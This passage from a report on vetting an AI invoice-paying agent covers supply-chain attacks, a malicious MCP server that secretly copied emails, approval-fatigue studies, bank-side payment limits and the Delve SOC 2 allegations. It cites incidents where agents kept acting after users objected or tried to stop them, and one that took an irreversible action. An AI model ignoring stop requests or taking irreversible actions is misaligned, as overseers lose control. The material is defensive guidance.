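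Attackers have since obtained valid provenance records for malicious packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that in May 2026 they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The packages belonged to TanStack, a set of popular tools for building web applications. The attack spread to packages from the model developer Mistral AI and from UiPath, which sells automation software. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how the attack worked. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an unsafe setting ran their code before anyone had approved it. That code altered a store of downloaded packages that the next release reused. During that release, the altered packages copied the build service's temporary identity token from memory and used it to publish and sign the malicious versions.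 The signed records correctly identified TanStack's source and build process.

SLSA's maintainers argue that the standard didn't fail, because the build service met only level 2. They have an interest in defending the standard, but the details support them. Level 3 requires that a build can't alter stored files used by another build or access signing secrets, and the attack depended on breaking both rules. The maintainers also note that the builds that released the malicious packages were marked "failed", so an alert for packages released by failed builds could have caught the attack within minutes.

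Level 3 would not have stopped an attack on Red Hat packages three weeks later. Unit 42, a security research team, found that the attackers had taken over an employee's account, skipped code review and added malicious code to the source. The build service, working correctly, then built and signed at least 32 malicious packages. SLSA's separate levels for source code record whether a change went through review, and a customer's tool could have rejected packages that lacked such a record.

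Tools made for AI agents add a further risk, because an agent may use them hundreds of times with nobody watching. Many agents connect to mailboxes, databases and other services through MCP (Model Context Protocol), and anyone can publish an MCP server, the program that provides such a connection. In September 2025 Koi Security found a malicious server called postmark-mcp, which imitated a genuine project for sending email. SC Media reports that its publisher released 15 harmless versions first. Version 1.0.16 then secretly sent a copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled, while the agent received only the usual confirmation that the message had been sent.

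If the invoice agent had used this server to write to suppliers, a component list would have included it from the first day, but a scanner would at first have had no public warning to match it against. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September, and the warning that scanners could read, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September. A vendor that waited two weeks before installing any new version would have avoided the malicious one, but waiting delays urgent repairs too unless the vendor makes exceptions for them. Checking the publisher would also have helped, because the package did not come from ActiveCampaign, the company behind the real one.

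Provenance can therefore show where software came from and whether anyone has altered it since, but not that it behaves well. SolarWinds customers and xz users got their software from the right source, and it was still dangerous. Even when nobody means any harm, a perfectly documented release of the invoice agent can still pay the wrong supplier.

### Models, prompts and tools

An agent's behavior also depends on parts that an ordinary component list leaves out. Both SBOM formats now have fields for AI models and the data used to train them. A vendor that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers can record a hash of the model's files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool in 2025 for signing such files, including through Sigstore. A customer's tool can then confirm that nobody has swapped the model, though a signature doesn't show what the model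 learned in training.

The list should also include prompts, because changing one sentence in the invoice agent's prompt could affect its payments as much as a code change. The vendor should give each prompt a version number and a hash, and can do the same with tool descriptions. If a tool is on another company's server, that company can rewrite its description at any time. The scaffold can store a hash of the description the vendor reviewed and stop using the tool if the text changes. This would not catch a server like postmark-mcp if its operator changed the code but not the description.

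The largest gap is the rented model, which is the agent's most important component. The invoice vendor never receives the model's files, so it can't hash them and can only list the model under the name its supplier provides. It can record the dated version it asked for, but it can't verify that the developer supplied exactly that version, or that the filters and other software around the model stayed the same. It also can't keep using the same version indefinitely, because developers eventually withdraw old versions.

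The vendor can partly make up for this by watching for changes in behavior. Suppose it runs 50 test invoices a day, drawn from a large stock, which costs $2.50 a day at the hypothetical price of five cents each used earlier. If an update raised the agent's error rate to 5%, the chance of seeing at least one error on the first day would be 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the rate rose only to 0.5%, the chance would be 22%. Even if nothing had changed, the agent that made one mistake in 600 would produce an error on about 8% of days, so the vendor should run more tests before concluding that the model has changed. Daily tests can quickly reveal that a model has become much worse at reading invoices, but they can't reveal that it has become slightly easier to fool with an attack nobody has tried.

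### The US supplier form

After the SolarWinds hack, a US executive order of May 2021 led to a standard form in which software suppliers declared that they followed certain secure development practices. Federal agencies had to obtain this declaration before using a supplier's software.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ended that requirement on 23 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". The form still exists, but each agency can now choose whether to use it and whether to ask for an SBOM, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

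Lipner, writing for the industry group SAFECode in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, says that any organization with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the form's requirements. That doesn't help a company of five that has no such program. A stronger criticism than the burden is that the form was only a first-party claim, although the legal risk of making a false declaration to the government gave it some weight. Small suppliers may not gain much from the form's withdrawal, since several agencies can now ask them for different documents instead of one standard form.

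### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes security a condition of selling hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess risks, test their products regularly, fix faults and keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the software's components. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that manufacturers generally have to handle security faults for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

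The SBOM rule requires the list to cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", so the invoice agent's manufacturer could comply by listing 40 of its 740 packages. The manufacturer also doesn't have to give the list to customers.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and faults that attackers are actively using to the authorities, starting with an early warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from these other duties until the manufacturer substantially modifies them, but the reporting duties still apply.

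Companies with fewer than 50 employees can't be fined for missing the deadline for the early warning, although they still have to send it. The exemption's original wording didn't refer to the paragraph that sets the fines for reporting failures, so the exemption had little effect until the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) added the reference.

All this probably doesn't apply to the invoice agent. Orrick's summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance says that software users access remotely, without installing it, regularly falls outside the Act. The guidance isn't binding, but the Act's introduction supports this reading and refers to a different law, Directive 2022/2555, for cloud services. That directive generally covers only medium-sized and larger companies, so a hosted agent from a vendor with five employees can fall outside both laws.

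The answer would change if the vendor also supplied a small program for the wholesaler to install, for instance to connect the agent to accounting software on an office computer. That program would be a product under the Act, and so would the vendor's own online service if the program couldn't work without it. The rented model would probably stay outside, because the Act excludes cloud services that someone else designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. Even then, the law would require records about the scaffold and very little about the part that reads the invoices. (Separate EU rules on liability for defective software may still apply.)

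### Adoption and cost

Companies are starting to keep component lists, partly because of the Act. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed organizations at the end of 2025. CADE's *ENISA report finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across Europe* reports that 78% had started work on SBOMs, though 44% had only reached a pilot or limited use. In ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), 62% cited the difficulty of making the lists complete as a barrier, and 28% cited a lack of skills or dedicated staff.

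Small companies may have an advantage here. *SBOMs Everyone's Generating Them, No One's Using Them*, a blog post by the security company Aikido that draws on the same survey, reports that 23% to 25% of micro and small enterprises said they had mature, automated SBOMs, compared with 4% to 6% of medium and large ones. A company with one product and one build process has less to automate. However, the companies assessed themselves, and an automated process can still produce empty SBOMs.

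ENISA's *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026) is less encouraging, finding that 57% of responding companies with fewer than ten employees had nobody responsible for cybersecurity. The 194 respondents were volunteers, and ENISA warns that small companies in general may be less prepared than those that responded. The two most popular requests were financial support and templates for the technical documents.

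These records cost a small vendor little. The three tools that Prado and colleagues tested are free, as is Sigstore, and once someone has set them up, they run with every release. Most of the expense is the time programmers spend on what the scanner finds. If it raised 60 warnings a month and each took ten minutes to investigate, a programmer would spend ten hours a month on them before making any repairs. The wholesaler could learn more from how the vendor handles those warnings than from the list itself. It could ask, for example, for the last five serious ones and the dates on which the vendor fixed them.

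## Permissions, trial runs and logs under the buyer's control

Tests, proofs and build records give the wholesaler evidence about the invoice agent. The wholesaler can rely less on this evidence by limiting what the agent can do.

Suppose the agent saves the wholesaler $10,000 a year after subtracting its price, and the worst it could do is empty an account that holds $200,000. On average, the wholesaler comes out ahead only if the chance of that loss is below 5% a year (10,000/200,000). If the agent can reach only an account that holds $20,000, the break-even chance rises to 50%. Fairly weak evidence can show that the risk is below 50%, but showing that it is below 5% takes much stronger evidence. These averages also understate the value of limiting the agent's access, because a company of 40 people might not survive losing $200,000.

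Security engineers call this principle least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access the job requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why this is hard with agents. A language model can do many different jobs, so developers can't list in advance the access it will need, and the user who has to set the limits may know nothing about security. An invoice agent is easier to restrict than a general assistant because it does the same job every day.

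The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an imaginary company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. No alert goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out an agent that sends payments, but perhaps not one that drafts them for a person to send.

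### Limits outside the vendor's software

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several places to apply least privilege: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which recipient and amount the agent may enter, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent. Most of these are in the vendor's scaffold, but the wholesaler can decide which accounts to connect, and it can often restrict recipients and amounts at its bank. A bank limit works even if the vendor's payment rule is faulty or the vendor runs a different version from the one it documented.

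| Limit | How the wholesaler sets it | How it can confirm it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mailbox | Suppliers send invoices to one address, and the agent can open only that mailbox | Look at the connected apps in the settings of both mailboxes | Leaks of the invoices themselves |
| Read-only access to accounts | Refuse permission to change records when connecting the agent | Ask the agent to change a test record | Leaks of anything it can read |
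| Payment limit | Set a limit for the agent's user in online banking | Submit a payment just over the limit to the wholesaler's own second account | Many payments just under the limit |
| Approved-payee list | Ask whether the bank offers one for outgoing payments | Submit $1 to an unlisted account the wholesaler owns | Duplicates, and payments to the wrong listed supplier |
| Dual approval | Require two people to approve each payment | Check that one approval doesn't release a $1 payment | Errors that both people miss |
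| Separate bank account | Transfer in only what is due, with no overdraft | Check the balance | Losses up to the balance |
| Revocation | Delete the agent's bank user and disconnect its apps | Do it once during the trial and see whether the agent stops | Payments already sent |

None of these checks requires security training, but the wholesaler would need outside help to find out how the vendor stores passwords or whether one customer's data can reach another customer.

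Bank settings can have surprising exceptions. Bank of Scotland's *Online payment control* lets a business cap what each user can pay without approval, or make someone a "create only" user whose payments need two other people to authorise them. But the cap applies to each payment in a batch, not the total, so a user with a £1,000 limit can send five payments of £1,000 at once. At the US bank Walden Mutual, setting the threshold to $0 sends all of a user's payments for approval, but the bank's *Dual Authorization User Guide* notes that administrators can approve transactions automatically. The agent should therefore never use an administrator's login.

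Old National's *Small Business Mobile* describes phone approvals for payments, new users and payment templates. Template approvals are useful because an altered template could redirect later payments. The bank also checks electronic transfers against a list of rules the business enters. Banks often offer such lists to stop other companies from withdrawing money, so the wholesaler should ask whether the list also covers outgoing payments. Since banks designed these controls for people, the wholesaler should also ask whether the agent's connection counts as a user with its own limits.

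Accounting software can be harder to restrict. An app that needed invoices from the accounting program Xero used to request a broad permission that also covered bank transactions and manual journal entries. Xero has split this permission up, and the narrower permissions went live for apps created after 2 March 2026, according to API Evangelist's repost of the company's announcement. Xero's *Granular Scopes* tells developers of older apps to switch by September 2027. The vendor chooses which permissions to request, and the wholesaler can only accept or refuse. When a customer re-authorises an older app, the app keeps the broad permission alongside the narrow one, so the customer should ask the vendor to confirm that the broad one has been removed. Staff roles can also be too broad. *User Role*, a request on Xero's ideas site, asks for a role that can draft bills but not approve them.

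The wholesaler also needs a way to stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of 30 agents, and on some business platforms customers can only stop all their agents at once. Telling an agent to stop may not work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 incidents and found 42 in which an attempt to stop the agent or hand the work to a person failed. In 25 of these, the agent carried on after the user objected. In another 60 incidents, the user had no real chance to intervene before the action took effect. Disconnecting the agent at the bank doesn't rely on the agent following an instruction, but it can't recover money already sent. Scheduling every payment for the next day would give someone time to cancel it.

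Some actions can't be undone. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that was supposed to book gym classes. It removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

### A trial on real invoices

Before the agent can pay anyone, the wholesaler can run it alongside its staff. The agent reads each real invoice and proposes a payment. The bookkeeper processes the same invoice as usual without seeing the proposal, because they might simply agree with it if they did. Someone then compares the two results.

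The trial takes little extra work, since the staff would have processed the invoices anyway. At 2,000 invoices a month, a 500-invoice trial takes about a week. If the agent and the bookkeeper disagree on 25 invoices, settling them at ten minutes each takes about four hours. Some of the errors uncovered will probably be the bookkeeper's.

If the agent chooses the right account and amount for all 500 invoices, the upper bound on its ordinary error rate is about 0.6%, the same as for an error-free test of that size run by the vendor. But the wholesaler's trial is better evidence because the vendor can't choose the invoices or hide a bad run.

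The trial provides much less evidence about rare cases. If one invoice in 1,000 is a credit note in a foreign currency, there is a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that the trial's 500 invoices will include none. If one in 5,000 is a forgery, there is a 90% chance that the trial will include no forgeries. Even if it does include one, the forgery won't show up as a disagreement if it fools both the agent and the bookkeeper.

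The wholesaler can plant some difficult cases, such as a duplicate invoice, one with a changed bank account and one with no matching order. An outside tester could supply a few with hidden instructions. An agent that handles twenty planted invoices without a mistake could still have a failure rate of 14%, so the trial mainly catches agents that fail often. Attackers also adapt, so the wholesaler needs the payee list at the bank even after a perfect trial.

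### How often people catch errors

After the trial, the agent could draft real payments for the bookkeeper to approve. Such approval is a common safeguard, but experiments suggest that people miss many errors.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers used a coding agent that asked permission before each command. Partway through the session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, is called approval fatigue.

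If 800 invoices a month need approval, the bookkeeper would get about 40 requests per working day and reach 50 on the second day. The bookkeeper may be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the results to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In ordinary use, according to Anthropic, users approved 97% of individual requests, most of which were probably safe, but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented. These figures suggest that users' decisions depend on the kind of question they are asked.

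People without software backgrounds did better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions. Another group, who first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, blocked only about 40%.

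The rules failed mostly because participants avoided firm decisions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. Some of the approved actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment. Still, the result favors a bank rule that refuses unlisted accounts over one that asks the bookkeeper about them.

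Checking more doesn't help if people check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks in which a coding agent sometimes made an error that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 errors. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the required test, but it was often too general to expose the fault. When they missed an error, they usually rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

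An obvious failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people.

People also switch approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust, and suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone.

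None of these experiments involved invoices, and a bookkeeper who knows the suppliers may catch more. The wholesaler can measure how many the bookkeeper catches by planting ten wrong payments a month among the approvals, all payable to its own second account. It should also make the important comparison easy, for instance by showing the supplier's previous account number next to the new one on the approval screen.

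### Widening permissions in stages

The wholesaler can give the agent more freedom as evidence accumulates. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this kind of phased deployment, including reducing access again after failures. The thresholds below are invented examples.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What people do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose | Read invoices and suggest payments | Pay invoices as usual and compare | 500 invoices with no wrong payment, and all planted cases caught |
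| 2. Draft | Create payments but not send them | Approve every payment | 1,500 more invoices with no wrong draft, and most planted errors caught by the approver |
| 3. Pay small amounts | Pay listed suppliers up to $200 | Approve the rest and recheck 50 unapproved payments a week | Three months with no wrong payment in the samples or suppliers' statements |
| 4. Pay ordinary amounts | Pay listed suppliers up to $500 | Approve the rest and keep rechecking a sample | Stay here unless the evidence changes |

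By the end of stage 2, the agent would have handled 2,000 invoices without a known error, which lowers the upper bound to 0.15%, or three errors a month. This assumes that the approver noticed every wrong draft, so a second person should recheck some approved drafts. When the model, prompts or tools change, the wholesaler can return to stage 2 for a week and repeat the planted cases.

Reviewers should record more than the number of errors they catch. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends separate counts for errors the reviewer corrected, errors the reviewer accepted, correct results the reviewer changed unnecessarily, and unclear cases passed to someone else. If the bookkeeper often changes payments that were right, requiring more approvals could make the process worse.

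### Logs that the vendor cannot edit

The vendor's log can show why the agent made a payment, but the vendor or an attacker who controlled the agent could alter it. The wholesaler already has other records in its bank statements, its accounting program's change history and its mailbox. Once a week, the bookkeeper can match every payment on the bank statement to an invoice and, where required, an approval. Any payment without a match needs an explanation, whatever the vendor's log contains.

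This works only if the agent can't change the records. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping approvals and counts of completed actions outside the model's prompt, because retries can cut off or replay the agent's transcript. For example, an agent that lost its record of a payment might send the payment again. The agent should also have its own username, so that its changes don't look like the bookkeeper's.

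Matching payments won't reveal a leak or show that an approved payment was right. To check for these problems, the wholesaler needs the vendor's record of what the agent read and did, preferably as a daily export that the wholesaler stores. Not every product offers such a record. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of 30 agents had no usage monitoring or notified users only when they reached a usage limit.

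### Track records

A new customer has no logs of its own and may ask for references, but the vendor won't offer customers who left after a bad payment. The wholesaler can therefore ask to speak to a former customer. It can also ask each reference whether anyone there compares the agent's payments with the bank statement, because a customer that never checks can be satisfied with an agent that makes mistakes.

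Public incident histories are also biased, because well-known products attract more researchers and attackers. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of 30 agents, including products from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A five-person vendor's clean history may only mean that nobody has looked. An honest account of an incident, including when the vendor discovered it, when it told customers and what it changed, can be better evidence than a claim that nothing has ever gone wrong.

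A vulnerability reporting program invites outsiders to report security faults, and a bug bounty pays them for it. Eighteen of the 30 agents had one or the other. A small vendor can publish an email address and a promise not to sue people who report faults in good faith. Publishing these proves little, and a count of reports is hard to interpret because it depends on how many people looked. The wholesaler could ask for a recent report and contact the person who made it, who has less reason than the vendor to flatter the product.

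### The cost of tight limits

A vendor may object that buyer-controlled permissions, trial runs and logs remove the reason to buy an agent and shift the vendor's safety work to the customer. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of how often people should confirm an agent's steps, quotes a participant who would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

Reviewing a draft can still be much faster than starting from scratch. *MADP* (2026) describes an invoice-processing system in which a person took about 45 seconds to review each flagged document, compared with 120 seconds to process an invoice by hand. At those speeds, the wholesaler would spend 25 hours a month reviewing all 2,000 invoices instead of 67 hours processing them. At stage 4 it would review only the 800 larger ones, which would take ten hours. The actual savings may be smaller, because fast reviews can miss errors.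 In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the hidden error.

Limiting rare actions takes much less time than approving common ones. If the wholesaler adds ten suppliers a month and spends ten minutes phoning each to confirm its bank account, maintaining the payee list takes less than two hours a month. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolating an agent from dangerous actions safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, but an invoice agent rarely needs new ones.

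The objection is stronger when the vendor leaves the customer to work out the limits. The vendor should request narrow permissions by default and supply instructions for the common banks and accounting programs. The wholesaler should count how often the limits delay genuine payments, and include its own time when calculating the cost of the service. At $30 an hour, ten hours of approvals add $300 a month to a service that costs about $1,000.

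## SOC 2 reports and the Delve case

A larger customer would probably ask the invoice vendor for a SOC 2 report before test results, proofs or build records. SOC 2 is the best-known attestation report, an independent accountant's written opinion on a company's statements about its own controls. A control is a routine, such as having a second programmer approve every code change, that reduces some risk.

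The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports in 2011. Before then, many technology companies advertised SAS 70 audits as a sign of good security, although accountants had designed them for controls that affect customers' financial statements. SOC 1 now covers those controls, while SOC 2 covers how a company protects and processes its customers' data. The developer of an agent that updates accounts and schedules payments could need both.

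### How the examination works

The vendor first writes a description of its system. In a signed statement called management's assertion, its managers declare that the description is accurate and that the vendor's controls are good enough to meet certain goals. The accountant then gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether they are right.

The goals come from the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Each company chooses its own controls to meet goals such as keeping unauthorized people out of the system. Nearly every report covers security, and the company decides which other categories to add. As a result, two companies with clean reports may have had quite different things checked. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*,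 AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki stresses that SOC 2 is therefore not a certification.

In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed and in place on a single date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For Type I, it might be enough to see that on 30 June the vendor's code repository required a second person to approve changes. For Type II, the accountant would sample the changes made from January to June and check that each sampled change was approved.

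Samples can miss problems. Suppose the vendor made 200 changes in those six months and ten of them had no approval. A random sample of 25 would miss all ten about a quarter of the time. If the sample included one, the accountant would record it as an exception, and the vendor could add an explanation. The opinion can still be clean if the exceptions aren't serious enough to keep the vendor from meeting one of the criteria, so a buyer needs to read the test results as well as the opinion.

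Some controls may not have been used during the period. If the vendor recorded no security incidents, for example, the accountant can't test whether it would have followed its incident plan.

The vendor can leave its subcontractors' controls out of the examination, and the invoice vendor would almost certainly leave out those of the model developer and the company that hosts its servers. According to the accounting firm Baker Tilly, the AICPA's guidance is that the description should include the vendor's controls for monitoring such subcontractors. In practice, this monitoring may consist of someone at the vendor reading the model developer's own SOC 2 report once a year.

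The description also lists controls that the vendor leaves to its customers. The invoice vendor might require customers to keep their supplier lists current and delete the logins of staff who leave. If the wholesaler does neither, even a clean opinion from the accountant doesn't fully apply to the wholesaler.

### A clean report on the invoice agent

Suppose the vendor receives a clean Type II report that covers security from January to June. The wholesaler could use the report to answer some of its questions.

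| The wholesaler's question | What the accountant tested | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who at the vendor can see our bank details? | Only approved staff had access, and the vendor removed the access of people who left | Whether a forged invoice could make the agent send the details out |
| Does anyone review changes to the agent? | A second programmer approved the sampled code changes | Changes to prompts, if the vendor treats them as settings, and updates to the rented model |
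| Does the model developer protect our invoices? | The vendor reviewed the developer's own report | The developer's actual controls |
| Will the agent pay the right account? | Nothing directly | How often it makes mistakes, with or without an attacker |

The processing integrity category would come closer to answering the last question, because it concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with proper authorization. But the accountant would still test the vendor's controls rather than the agent. For example, the vendor's control might be to recheck 50 payments every week and correct any errors. If staff did this, the control worked, even if they found three wrong payments each time.

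So a SOC 2 report can be truthful and clean even if any competent forger could fool the company's agent. The report is still worth having for the risks it does cover. For example, a dishonest employee at the vendor could copy the bank details of all 50 customers, and the wholesaler cannot check on its own whether the vendor guards against that.

### Why buyers require a report, and what it costs

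Like any outside check, one SOC 2 report can serve all 50 of the vendor's customers. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* says some customers use SOC reports to decide whether to start or continue doing business with a supplier. Many companies now require one in their contracts. Asking for a report also protects the employee who approves the purchase, since nobody is likely to blame that person for following the usual procedure if something goes wrong.

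A small company can expect its first Type II report to cost tens of thousands of dollars, including software and staff time, and to take most of a year. Preparation might take two months, the test period six, and the accountant's work another month or two. If the invoice vendor spent $30,000 a year on the report, that would be $600 for each of its 50 customers, or 5% of what each pays. With only five customers, it would be $6,000 each, or half of what each pays.

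Dozens of software companies sell tools meant to make the process easier by connecting to a company's systems and collecting evidence automatically, for example by recording every day who has administrator access. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, welcomes such tools but reports that some providers promise results in weeks or even hours. Most of these software companies can't issue SOC 2 reports because they are not accounting firms, so they refer customers to accountants, often at small firms.

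### The allegations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, was one of these tool providers. It went through the startup program Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025. Delve advertised that its AI could make a company compliant in days.

In December 2025, a few hundred Delve customers received an email saying that their audit reports were fraudulent and had leaked through a public spreadsheet. An employee of one of these customers then investigated with people at others. In March 2026, writing anonymously in *Delve* as Deepdelver (2026), this employee accused the company of selling fake compliance. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typing error.

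Deepdelver's central allegation is that Delve wrote the accountants' test procedures and conclusions before anyone had checked the customer's evidence, and that the audit firms then signed them. Delve's customers believed that US accounting firms were doing the work, but Deepdelver claims that the firms operated from India through US shell companies, and that two of them handled more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months. If these allegations are true, the reports contained no independent opinion.

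Deepdelver also described being a customer. Delve's salespeople said the process would take ten hours of work instead of the usual hundreds. They first asked for $15,000 and eventually accepted $6,000, which also covered a second security certificate and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by hired testers). As soon as Deepdelver's company had an account, it could publish a web page listing its security measures, before doing any of the work. The page mentioned a penetration test and data recovery exercises that never took place.

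Delve's software then presented a series of pre-filled forms, including ten standard risks, three imaginary security incidents and the minutes of board meetings that hadn't happened. The customer only had to accept them. Deepdelver's company also adopted policies that its staff knew to be inaccurate, because correcting them would have taken a week. Deepdelver admits this openly, which makes the account more believable. The admission also shows that a customer who suspected something was wrong still accepted and used the report.

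The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. The leaked documents can show that the reports were alike, and Deepdelver saw the ready-made evidence first-hand. But an investigator would need an accountant's own test records to show that the accountant did no work.

### Delve's response and the aftermath

Delve denied fabricating reports and said that independent auditors issued them. In a 20 March blog post described in Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company argued that overlap between reports was to be expected because most compliance tools let customers adopt a standard set of controls. Delve called its templates "starting points only" and said customers were responsible for reviewing and finishing them. Its chief executive called the source of the leak a hacker rather than a whistleblower, according to WeMoral.

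Part of this defense is reasonable. Hundreds of small software companies rent the same cloud services and face the same risks, so their lists of controls should look alike. But it doesn't explain why accountants would reach identical conclusions, in identical words, about hundreds of companies with different staff and systems, or why a template would include minutes of a meeting.

Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) reports that Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory around 3 April and asked the founders to leave. In a leaked message, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, reportedly wrote that the community's trust had broken down. By then Delve had also been accused of selling a customer's open-source software as its own product, so the removal is not a finding that the audit reports were false.

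In late March, attackers stole the publishing credentials for LiteLLM, a widely used package that connects software to AI models, and released two malicious versions. They were available for about 40 minutes, but thousands of businesses were affected, including the recruiting company Mercor. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance news site, describes five lawsuits against Mercor. One, filed in federal court in Texas, also names Delve and the company behind LiteLLM, which had obtained its SOC 2 report through Delve. The plaintiffs allege that the company displayed the report to users such as Mercor as proof of strong security, and that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports.

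These allegations were unproven when ComplianceHub.Wiki described them, and no court had found any defendant liable. The plaintiffs may also find it hard to show that a genuine examination would have prevented the attack. It would have tested who could publish new versions, but companies with genuine reports also have credentials stolen. After the attack, LiteLLM's developer left Delve and said it would get a new report through Vanta, another tool provider.

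### Why weak reports can spread

The incentives that could produce worthless reports exist throughout the market, whatever the courts decide about Delve. A vendor usually seeks a report because a sale depends on it. An accountant who finds problems delays that sale, so a vendor that cares only about the sale will prefer one who finds none.

The company under examination pays the accountant, who hopes to be hired again the following year. Referrals from a tool provider add to the pressure to give a good opinion. For example, an accounting firm that gets 200 clients a year from one provider and charges each $5,000 would lose $1 million a year if it gave one of them a bad opinion and the provider stopped sending clients. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about relying on one provider for referrals, and about contracts in which the provider sets the deadline, sets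 the accountant's fee as part of a package, or charges the accountant for access to evidence.

The buyer could counteract this by reading the report carefully, but often has little reason to. If the contract requires only that the vendor have a SOC 2 report, the buyer's staff can file it and approve the purchase. The wholesaler might want to read it but would struggle to tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

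Confidentiality makes copied reports harder to notice. Vendors may give SOC 2 reports only to readers who know enough about the system and the service, and they usually require those readers to keep the contents secret. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that anyone who compared five reports from a template-based provider would find them the same apart from the logo. But a buyer normally sees only one. In Delve's case, outsiders could make the comparison only after 494 reports leaked.

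Careful accountants then face the same problem as sellers of good cars in Akerlof's model. Their work costs more, and a buyer who doesn't read the reports can't tell it from careless work. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, says medium-sized accounting firms are under intense pressure to lower their fees.

Fake reports also reduce the value of real ones. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of 100 vendors protect their customers' data properly and 40 don't, and that 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones can pass a genuine examination. A report then raises the chance that a vendor is good from 60% to 77%. If half of the bad vendors that would fail can instead buy a report from an accountant who checks nothing, the chance falls to 66% for a buyer who can't tell the two kinds of report apart. This example concerns only how well vendors protect data.

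### Licenses, peer review and legal risk

Defenders of SOC 2 point out that a false report is already illegal or punishable. US state laws allow only licensed accountants to perform these examinations and require them to follow the AICPA's standards, so anyone who signs a report without a license breaks the law. An accountant who signs without doing the work can lose the license that all their other work depends on. A vendor that exaggerates on its own website usually risks much less. Pawlicki says a SOC 2 examination gives as high a level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.

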